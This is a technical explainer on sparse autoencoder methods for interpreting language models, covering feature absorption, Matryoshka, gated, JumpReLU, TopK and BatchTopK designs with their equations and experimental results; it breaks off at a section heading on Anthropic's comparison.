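Suppose a language model has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short". Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so its activation vector is $(1,\,1)$, while other S-words give $(1,\,0)$. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction. On "short" both are active at strength 1, and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. A second dictionary reconstructs everything equally well at a lower cost:

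- The general feature keeps the column $(1,\,0)$, but its encoder row becomes $(1,\,-1)$. Its activation is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".
- The specific feature has the column $(1,\,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the encoder row $(0,\,\sqrt{2})$. Its activation is $\sqrt{2}$ on "short" and 0 on other S-words.

For the word "short", the second dictionary activates one feature instead of two, which lowers the penalty to $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" but actually means "starts with S, except for the word 'short'".

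Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from four known directions in 50 dimensions. When the four directions occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all of them. When the second direction occurred only together with the first, the first feature stopped activating whenever the second direction was present, and the second feature's column became a mixture of both directions. The features for the other two directions were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

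For real models, they used the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to labeled activation vectors) to detect each letter. They then compared the probes with the features of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. No autoencoder had features that classified first letters as well as the probes did.

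In one dictionary, feature 6510 appears to detect words starting with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active there instead. Its column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction.

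Switching off feature 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the team removed the S component from the feature's column, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relies on the S component for this word, and the dictionary stores that component in the feature for "short".

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders on other models, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a warning signal. A deception feature could look right on its strongest examples and still fail to activate on particular kinds of deception that have their own features.

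Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then moved the first-letter information to another token and switching off features on the original token has little effect. *SAEBench* therefore skips the switching-off step and compares each feature's contribution with the probe direction. Later designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), still use the first-letter test. Spelling is only one kind of hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts.

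### Nested dictionaries

Absorption lowers the loss because the specific feature can do the general one's work. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, remove this advantage by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself. Like the Russian dolls in the name, each smaller dictionary sits inside the next. Leaving out an auxiliary term for dead features, the loss is

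$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d-\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\rVert_2^2$$

In their main experiment, $\mathcal{M}$ contains the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first term uses only the first 2,048 features, the second uses the first 6,144, and so on. The autoencoder enforces sparsity with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token over a batch instead of the number on each token.

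In the earlier example, suppose the general feature "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and the specific feature "short" is in a later group. The first term then has to reconstruct $(1,\,1)$ without "short". If the general feature is active, the reconstruction is $(1,\,0)$ and the squared error is 1, compared with 2 if it is inactive. Absorption now adds 1 to every term that leaves out the specific feature, so the loss favors keeping the general feature active. The best column for "short" is then $(0,\,1)$, which supplies only the missing component.

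Bussmann and colleagues saw the difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In a dictionary with 1,000 features, this feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary with 25,000 features had both a Lily feature and a general feature for female words that still responded to "Lily".

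On Gemma-2-2B, they compared nested and ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested autoencoders are slightly worse at reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. They did considerably better in tests of whether switching off a few features removes one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, they improved or stayed level on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

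The paper presents nesting as a way to train dictionaries of any size, but its largest dictionary is 512 times smaller than Anthropic's largest for Sonnet. Researchers still have to choose the nested sizes, which determine how many features count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the loss doesn't guarantee that the same useful features appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

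### Whether any size is the right one

If language models had a definite list of basic features, the right dictionary would match it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach such a list. They looked for signs that small dictionaries miss features and that the features of large ones can be broken down further.

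For the first test, they added individual features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, both trained on GPT-2 Small. Some features improved the reconstruction, so they supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse by duplicating information it already had. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary mostly improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

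Some features in the larger dictionary each resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that they are combinations. Once the dictionary has room for every combination, a sparsity penalty can favor a single "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square", just as it can favor a single feature for "the in physics".

To break such combinations down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 columns. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance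 in the columns, so the breakdown leaves out much of what distinguishes the original features.

These results make it unlikely that simply enlarging a standard autoencoder leads to a complete list of basic features. They don't rule out such a list, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists. They studied two models, and none of their dictionaries was close to the size of Anthropic's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes the width of the dictionary, which researchers choose, from the number of features in the model, which they don't know.

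Adding features to a dictionary can also subdivide concepts that vary continuously instead of representing new ones. Michaud and colleagues trained small L1 autoencoders on points from a circle, the shape on which some models represent the days of the week. A few features can cover the circle roughly, but the loss kept falling as dozens of features divided it into smaller arcs. If the loss on such a shape falls as $k^{-\beta}$ with $k$ features, and $\beta$ is smaller than the $\alpha$ of the frequency distribution, most new features subdivide common shapes instead of representing rarer concepts. In a simulation with one such shape, a dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct concepts.

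Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in real models, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in them. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss soon stopped falling, so the problem may not arise with realistic shapes. The Sonnet results are also mildly reassuring, because the frequency threshold fell about as fast as one divided by the number of live features across all three dictionaries. It would have fallen more slowly if subdivision had taken a growing share of the features. The Sonnet evidence covers only single-word concepts and dictionaries with up to 12 million live features.

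The best width also depends on the model. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four models facts about fictional authors and then tried to make them forget one author by suppressing the features most specific to that author. They measured selectivity, the increase in loss on the facts to forget divided by the increase on the facts to keep:

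| Model | 4K features | 16K features | 64K features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

Wider dictionaries helped a lot in the two largest models and hurt slightly in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues attribute the gains to better separation between the features active on the two sets of facts. In Llama, however, the overlap among the most relevant features rose slightly between 4K and 16K, although selectivity improved. The comparison also favors wide dictionaries in that the team suppressed between 50 and 500 features at every width, and 500 features are 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest.

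Leask and colleagues advise training dictionaries of several sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task. This is practical for GPT-2, but for a model like Sonnet it requires several large training runs.

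## Gated sparse autoencoders

In a standard sparse autoencoder, a feature is active if its activation is above zero, and the size of the activation determines how much of the feature goes into the reconstruction. Training needs a sparsity penalty to limit how many features are active, since far too many would be otherwise. But the usual L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, making the activations too small, even though estimating a feature's strength requires no penalty. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed an encoder that separates detecting features from estimating their strength and applies L1 only to detection. The final version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, was presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

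In an online discussion of the first version, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that L1 biases whatever it trains, and that shrinkage is just one of those biases. They argued that an autoencoder should therefore use as little information as possible from the part that L1 trains. The minimum is one bit per feature, which indicates whether the feature is on or off.

### The gate and the magnitude

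The gated encoder computes two pre-activations for each feature. One of them, written $\pi_i$, controls a gate, and the other gives the magnitude:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi} = W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}>0]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The expression $\mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}>0]$ is a list with a 1 for each feature whose gate pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A feature with a closed gate therefore has an activation of zero, and a feature with an open gate has the activation that the magnitude part computes. The decoder is the same as in a standard autoencoder.

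A second encoder matrix would add half as many parameters again. The team avoided this by making each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ a rescaled copy of the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{mag},i} = e^{r_i}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate},i}$$

The scale $r_i$ is one entry of a learned vector $\mathbf{r}_{\text{mag}}$. Taking its exponential keeps the factor positive, so the gate and the magnitude always respond to the same direction. Each feature has only two more parameters than in a standard autoencoder, this scale and a second bias. For activation vectors of length 512 and 131,072 features, a standard autoencoder has about 134 million weights. A separate magnitude matrix would add 67 million, whereas the shared version adds about 262,000 parameters.

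### A threshold in place of a shifted ReLU

Because the gate and the magnitude share a direction, a single activation function can replace them. For one feature, let $u=\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)$. The gate opens when $u>-b_{\text{gate}}$, and the magnitude pre-activation is $z=e^{r}u+b_{\text{mag}}$. Multiplying both sides of the gate's condition by $e^r$ and adding $b_{\text{mag}}$ turns it into a condition on $z$:

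$$z>\theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}}-e^{r}\,b_{\text{gate}}$$

The activation is $z$ when $z$ exceeds $\theta$, and zero otherwise. This is called a JumpReLU with threshold $\theta$ because the output jumps from 0 to $\theta$ as $z$ crosses the threshold. If $\theta$ is zero or negative, the function is an ordinary ReLU.

Suppose $r=0$, $b_{\text{mag}}=0$ and $b_{\text{gate}}=-1$, which gives a threshold of 1. A standard encoder can also ignore inputs below 1 if its bias is $-1$, but it then subtracts 1 from everything above the threshold:

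| Input $u$ | Gate pre-activation | Gated output | ReLU with bias −1 | The same ReLU, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling the ReLU's output makes it correct for an input of 2, but too low for weaker inputs and too high for stronger ones. No single scale factor is correct for all of them, because a ReLU measures strength from the point at which it switches on.

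An encoder needs a threshold above zero because features interfere with one another. In the first version of the paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial feature. When the feature is absent, interference makes its encoder's reading vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the reading varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU that switches on at 0 would be active on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16%, while 98% of the inputs with the feature still activate it. A JumpReLU can apply this higher threshold without changing the readings above 1. The team had not checked the example against real activations and warned that it "could be totally off."

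The penalties themselves provide a second argument for the threshold. Suppose a feature has pre-activation $z$ and its activation $a$ can take any value. With an L1 penalty, the loss is $(z-a)^2+\lambda a$. As in the shrinkage example, the best activation is $z-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative, which is a shifted ReLU. If the penalty is instead a fixed $\lambda$ whenever the feature is active, the best activation is $z$ when $z^2>\lambda$ and zero otherwise, which is a JumpReLU. In the table, the ReLU with bias $-1$ is optimal for an L1 penalty with $\lambda=2$, and the gated output is optimal for a fixed penalty of 1. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalizes this argument and uses it to explain why JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders outperform ReLU ones. The gated design has the activation function that suits an L0 penalty, but its training still relies on L1.

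### A loss with three parts

The simplest loss would be the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the number of open gates, but that number, like L0, has no useful gradient.

The team therefore applied the penalty to the positive part of the gate pre-activation, which does have a slope, and added a third term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\rVert_2^2}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

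Without the auxiliary term, training would end with every feature switched off. The gradient of the reconstruction error can't pass through the gate's step function, so it reaches the shared directions only through the magnitudes and never reaches the gate bias $b_{\text{gate}}$. The only gradient on that bias would come from the sparsity penalty, which always pushes it down. The auxiliary term counteracts this by requiring the positive parts of the gate pre-activations to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ as well.

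The sparsity and auxiliary terms together are the loss of a standard autoencoder, applied to the gate. The L1 penalty shrinks the gate's activations, as it does in a standard autoencoder, but the gated autoencoder uses them only to determine which features are on.

The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which has the current decoder weights but doesn't update them. If the decoder were also trained on the gate's shrunken activations, it would pick up some of the biases the design is meant to avoid. Instead, it is trained only on the reconstruction term, where the activations have their full size.

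To see how the terms interact, suppose the input contains a single feature at strength $s$, its decoder column has length 1, and $\lambda=2$. The sparsity and auxiliary terms together are lowest when the gate pre-activation is $s-1$, so training moves $b_{\text{gate}}$ to $-1$. The reconstruction term is lowest when the magnitude is $s$, so $b_{\text{mag}}$ stays at 0. This gives the encoder in the table, with a threshold of 1. In a standard autoencoder, the same penalty would shrink every activation by $\lambda/2=1$, whereas here that amount becomes the threshold. Overlapping features complicate this, but the L1 penalty still applies only to the gate, not the magnitude.

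Samuel Marks, whose open-source dictionaries followed the October recipe, questioned this loss in the online discussion because the auxiliary term trains the gate to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ accurately, which the gate doesn't need to do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that standard autoencoders had already shown that penalized reconstruction teaches an encoder to detect features, even if it gets their strength wrong. They chose the task because they expected it to work, and it did, but they thought better auxiliary tasks or entirely different losses might exist. Google DeepMind's next design, JumpReLU, trains the threshold directly and doesn't need an auxiliary task.

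Training runs the decoder twice on every batch, once for the reconstruction term and once for the auxiliary term, so each step takes 50% more compute than in a standard autoencoder of the same width. Total training time usually grows by much less, because much of it is spent generating activation vectors with the language model or reading them from disk. The auxiliary term is not needed after training, so running a gated autoencoder then takes about as much compute as running a standard one.

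### Results on three language models

The team tested the design on GELU-1L, a one-layer model similar to the one in Anthropic's October 2023 work, and on two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Google's open Gemma-7B. On GELU-1L they used MLP neuron activations. On the larger models they used MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B.

The standard autoencoders had 50% more features to make up for the extra compute the gated ones used per step. Most of the gated dictionaries had 131,072 features and most of the standard ones had 196,608. Both kinds had decoder columns of length 1 and used resampling for dead features. Each run covered 1.2 to 1.6 billion activation vectors, and the team found that little improved after about the first billion.

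At many sites the gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features for the same loss recovered. These pairs of runs from layer 20 of Gemma-7B have nearly equal scores:

| Activation vectors | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Standard: L0 | Standard: loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 12.3 | 97.1% | 27.8 | 97.2% |
| MLP output | 24.4 | 87.8% | 56.8 | 87.2% |
| Attention output | 55.2 | 92.7% | 97.3 | 92.5% |

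The residual-stream scores look high because of the zero baseline. Replacing the activations with either design's reconstruction raised Gemma's cross-entropy loss from 2.54 to about 3.03, while setting them to zero raised it to 19.6. In the online discussion, OpenAI's Leo Gao questioned this baseline and the team agreed it was poor. A different baseline would change the scale of the scores but not the order of the two designs, because both are scored against the same baseline at any one site.

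The main text reports a Pareto improvement at every site, although an appendix mentions one exception in Gemma-7B. The attention output at layer 27 also gave strange scores of over 100%. Replacing the activations there with their average lowered the model's loss, because the text the team used differed from Gemma's original training data.

Dead features make some of the other comparisons hard to interpret. At layer 20, between 88% and 97% of the features were alive in the three standard runs in the table, so those comparisons are reasonably fair. On the residual stream at layer 27, a standard autoencoder with an L0 of 63 recovered 62% of the loss and a gated one with an L0 of 54 recovered 90%. But only about 6,000 of the standard autoencoder's features (3%) were alive, compared with about 44,000 in the gated one. A gap that large mainly shows that the standard run had failed. Rajamanoharan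 and colleagues found no clear pattern in which runs had many dead features. They tuned the standard autoencoder's learning rate systematically only on GELU-1L.

The case for the gated design is therefore strongest where both kinds of autoencoder trained well. At layer 20, the gated autoencoder has about half the L0 of the non-gated one, which has more features.

### Measuring the remaining shrinkage

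The team also checked whether the gated autoencoders had less shrinkage. They asked how much all the reconstructions would have to grow or shrink to minimize the squared error. If the best multiplier is $1/\gamma$, then

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. Unlike a comparison of lengths, this measure does not count a missed feature as shrinkage. Suppose the input is $(1,\,1)$ and the autoencoder misses the second of two perpendicular features but reconstructs the first at full strength. The reconstruction, $(1,\,0)$, is shorter than the input, but $\gamma=1$ because no rescaling would bring it closer. If the autoencoder also halves the first feature, the reconstruction is $(0.5,\,0)$ and $\gamma=0.5$.

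Marks pointed out that the formula for $\gamma$ in the first version of the paper was wrong. For an input of 1 and a reconstruction of 1/2, it gave 0.58 instead of 0.5. The original and corrected formulas agree when there is no shrinkage, so the correction made little difference to the results for the gated autoencoders.

On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, $\gamma$ was between 0.99 and 1.02 for nearly all the gated runs. For standard runs with most of their features alive, it was between 0.77 and 0.88, and it tended to be lowest where the penalty was strongest. The gated design therefore removes the average bias almost completely, though individual features' activations could still be too high or too low if the errors cancel out.

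### Blind ratings of the features

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more interpretable features, as Anthropic had found with its tanh penalty two months earlier. The Google DeepMind team therefore rated the interpretability of a random sample of features from both designs: 150 from Pythia-2.8B, with five raters, and 192 from Gemma-7B, with seven. The raters were team members or their colleagues, all experienced in this kind of work. They saw the features in random order without knowing which autoencoder, site or layer each came from, except that they rated features from Gemma's attention outputs separately.

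For each feature, a rater looked for an explanation that fitted the text on which the feature was most active, then judged whether the feature was interpretable, answering "yes" (scored 2), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0). The team paired each gated feature with a standard one from the same model, layer and site, rated by the same rater.

The gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The average would be about the same if the gated feature scored one point higher in one pair out of eight and tied in the rest. A one-sided test of whether gated features were more interpretable gave $p=.060$, slightly above the usual cutoff of .05. When each model was analyzed separately, the intervals included zero.

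The difference came almost entirely from the MLP outputs, where the gated features scored 0.40 points higher ($p=.003$). The difference was 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. The MLP result remains significant after a simple correction for testing three sites, but the paper doesn't explain it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds of features are similarly interpretable. That is a fair reading of 171 pairs, which are enough to rule out a failure like that of the tanh penalty. The raters seemed to differ in how they judged features, so the scores are partly subjective.

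### Which parts of the design matter

A gated autoencoder differs from a standard one in several ways at once, so the team changed individual parts and retrained on GELU-1L:

- **Unfreezing the decoder in the auxiliary term** made performance worse. This supports the idea that the decoder should not learn from activations trained with L1.
- **Removing $\mathbf{r}_{\text{mag}}$**, so that the gate and the magnitude differ only in their biases, made performance slightly worse.
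- **Giving the gate and the magnitude separate weights** also made performance slightly worse, although a more flexible encoder could in principle do everything the shared one does.

Removing $\mathbf{r}_{\text{mag}}$ worsened results only slightly, so the paper's conclusion that every key part of the method is necessary is too strong for that part. All of these tests also used one site in a one-layer model.

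Gao asked whether the design needs the magnitude bias $b_{\text{mag}}$. The team hadn't tested this, but pointed out that the obvious way to eliminate it is to set it to $e^{r}b_{\text{gate}}$. The threshold formula then gives $\theta = 0$ and the encoder is a rescaled ReLU with no jump, so a nonzero threshold requires the separate bias.

Rescaling the activations of a frozen standard autoencoder corrects the shrinkage but closes only a small part of the gap to a gated autoencoder. The gated autoencoder must therefore have learned better directions in its encoder, its decoder or both.

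To find out whether the gain came from better dictionaries or better encoders, the team discarded the encoders and used gradient pursuit to find sparse activations for each dictionary. Gradient pursuit is a search algorithm that adds features one after another and is much more powerful than an encoder. Gated dictionaries did slightly better at most levels of sparsity, but the best standard dictionary, from a run with an L0 of about 99, was roughly as good as the best gated one, from a run with an L0 of about 20. The encoders differed more, with the gated encoder coming closer to what gradient pursuit could achieve with the same dictionary. Better dictionaries therefore seem to explain only part of the gain, with much of the rest coming from an encoder that is better at picking out the right features.

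In the search, the team also found, to its surprise, that dictionaries from runs with an L0 of about 100 gave better reconstructions with only 10 active features than dictionaries from runs with an L0 of about 10. A strong sparsity penalty may damage the directions themselves. Alternatively, L0 may be a misleading label for these runs, because standard autoencoders have many barely active features.

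### Objections to the design

The main result is also open to an objection, because L0 counts those barely active features in full. If many of the 27.8 active features in the standard residual-stream run were this weak, researchers could set all small activations to zero after training. This would lower L0 with little harm to reconstruction and without a new architecture.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept that this might close some of the gap, but they did not try it. Their test with the frozen autoencoder doesn't show whether it would, because it kept the standard encoder's set of active features, including the weak ones. The factor of two in L0 could therefore come partly from better features and partly from a cutoff that is easy to add to any autoencoder. The results with gradient pursuit don't depend on weak activations in the same way, and with that method the best standard and gated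 dictionaries performed similarly.

A more expressive autoencoder might also overfit. Language models have no step functions, so an encoder with a jump could pick out patterns that the language model can't detect. This is a milder form of Bricken and colleagues' concern about algorithms that are "too strong". The Google DeepMind team saw no sign of overfitting when it measured reconstruction on more than a million tokens held out from training, and people could interpret the features. The gated design also adds only two parameters per feature, which leaves little room for memorizing data. But good reconstruction on new text doesn't show that the language model uses the features in its computation, and the team did not test whether it does.

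The jump causes a more definite problem for researchers who use gradients to trace how features affect each other. One such method, integrated gradients, moves an input gradually from a starting point to its actual value and adds up the slopes along the way. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1, and its pre-activation moves from 0 to 1.5:

1. Between 0 and 1 the activation stays at zero, so the slopes add up to 0.
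2. At 1 the activation jumps from 0 to 1. The jump has no width, so it adds nothing to the sum.
3. Between 1 and 1.5 the slope is 1, which adds 0.5.

The method gives a total effect of 0.5, but the activation actually rises by 1.5. The method also gives 0.5 for a ReLU with a bias of $-1$, where that is the correct answer. Marks at first thought that smaller steps would fix the problem, but withdrew this after Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, pointed out that the method uses only slopes and so can't detect the jump. Nanda thought that attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, would fail too, although he had not fully worked through the mathematics.

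Researchers can avoid the error by changing the input and rerunning the model, but this takes far more compute when there are thousands of features to test. The problem comes from having a threshold, so it applies equally to JumpReLU autoencoders.

### The version with a length-weighted penalty

The original gated autoencoders still depended on two parts of the October recipe: decoder columns of length 1 and the resampling of dead features. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, published in the same month as the gated design, had dropped both. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues combined the two approaches in their JumpReLU paper by weighting the gated penalty by the length of each decoder column:

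$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2$$

They also unfroze the decoder in the auxiliary term. It makes sense to combine this change with the new penalty, which pushes every decoder column to become shorter. With a frozen copy of the decoder, the auxiliary term could not counter that push, and the reconstruction term would counter it only weakly, because a larger $\mathbf{r}_{\text{mag}}$ can make up for a shorter column. The columns could then keep shrinking while the encoder weights grew. With the decoder unfrozen, shortening a column directly worsens the auxiliary reconstruction.

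The team started the decoder columns at length 0.1, copied their directions into the encoder, and increased $\lambda$ over the first 10,000 steps. These settings also match Anthropic's April recipe or are close to it. On Gemma 2 9B, this version reconstructed about as well as the original without any resampling. Unfreezing the decoder had made results worse on GELU-1L, so the new penalty may have offset some of that harm. The main gain is convenience, because training no longer stops periodically to replace dead features.

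The same paper found that JumpReLU autoencoders reconstruct more accurately than gated ones at equal sparsity, and they need no auxiliary term. However, gated autoencoders had fewer features active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated autoencoders may already reconstruct almost as well as possible without such features, in which case JumpReLU's advantage would partly depend on them.

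Most later work has nevertheless used other designs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for the open Qwen3 models, citing earlier work that found it slightly better than gated and TopK autoencoders. Gated autoencoders remain a common baseline. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which extends the design to anticorrelated features, compares its method with a gated autoencoder that still has the frozen decoder of April 2024. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes gated autoencoders in its tests on models from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B.

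## Anthropic's comparison of gated, TopK and standard autoencoders

A gated autoencoder keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the gate. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with a TopK encoder, which activates a fixed number of features on every token. Anthropic then trained gated and TopK autoencoders to test whether either was better than its standard design.

### Keeping the K largest pre-activations

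The TopK encoder computes a pre-activation for every feature, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2$$

A TopK autoencoder has the same decoder as a standard autoencoder, and its main loss is the reconstruction error alone. If $K=2$ and four features have pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, their activations are 5, 4, 0 and 0. No penalty pulls the first two down, so there is no systematic shrinkage. Researchers can also choose L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

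This encoder has no bias of its own. When Gao and colleagues added one, training converged slightly faster but reached the same error. Without the bias, TopK works like a JumpReLU that sets a new threshold for each token so that exactly $K$ features pass. In the example, any threshold between 3 and 4 would work.

On GPT-2 with 32,768 features, TopK autoencoders reconstructed better than standard ones at the same L0 and about as well as gated ones. The gap between TopK and standard autoencoders grew with dictionary size. TopK autoencoders also degraded GPT-2's predictions less than other designs with the same squared error. The team saw the same pattern on GPT-4 but was less confident in those runs.

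### Dead features and the GPT-4 run

TopK doesn't stop features from dying. A feature outside the top $K$ gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so one that never reaches the top $K$ can't improve. Gao and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss, which works as follows:

1. Mark a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the live features leave, $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
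3. Take the 512 dead features with the largest pre-activations and decode them into an estimate of that error, $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$.
4. Add a small multiple of the estimate's own squared error to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert_2^2$$

The value of 512 is for GPT-2. In general the team used a power of two close to half the length of the activation vector, and training was not very sensitive to this number or to the factor of 1/32. The idea comes from ghost gradients, but this loss takes much less compute. It adds only about 10% to training compute because it reuses pre-activations that the encoder has already computed.

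With this loss and the transposed initialization, Gao and colleagues trained 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. That left about 15 million live features, more than the 11.7 million in Anthropic's dictionary, even though Anthropic's was twice as large. The two runs used different language models and differed in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. Gao's team lacked the compute to train until the loss stopped improving.

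### BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues thought that using exactly $K$ features on every token was probably not ideal and that fixing only the average would be better. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by ranking the pre-activations of all $B$ tokens in a batch together and keeping the $B\times K$ largest.

Suppose a batch has two tokens and $K=2$. The first token has pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and the second has 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. Both methods average two features per token, but BatchTopK keeps the first token's 3 instead of the second token's 0.3.

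After training, a feature's activation should not depend on what other text is in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a single threshold for all features, which makes the trained autoencoder a JumpReLU autoencoder. They estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches.

In one autoencoder, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest active features were mostly start-of-text markers, which have little to represent. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the features, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its autoencoders.

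### How Anthropic set up its comparison

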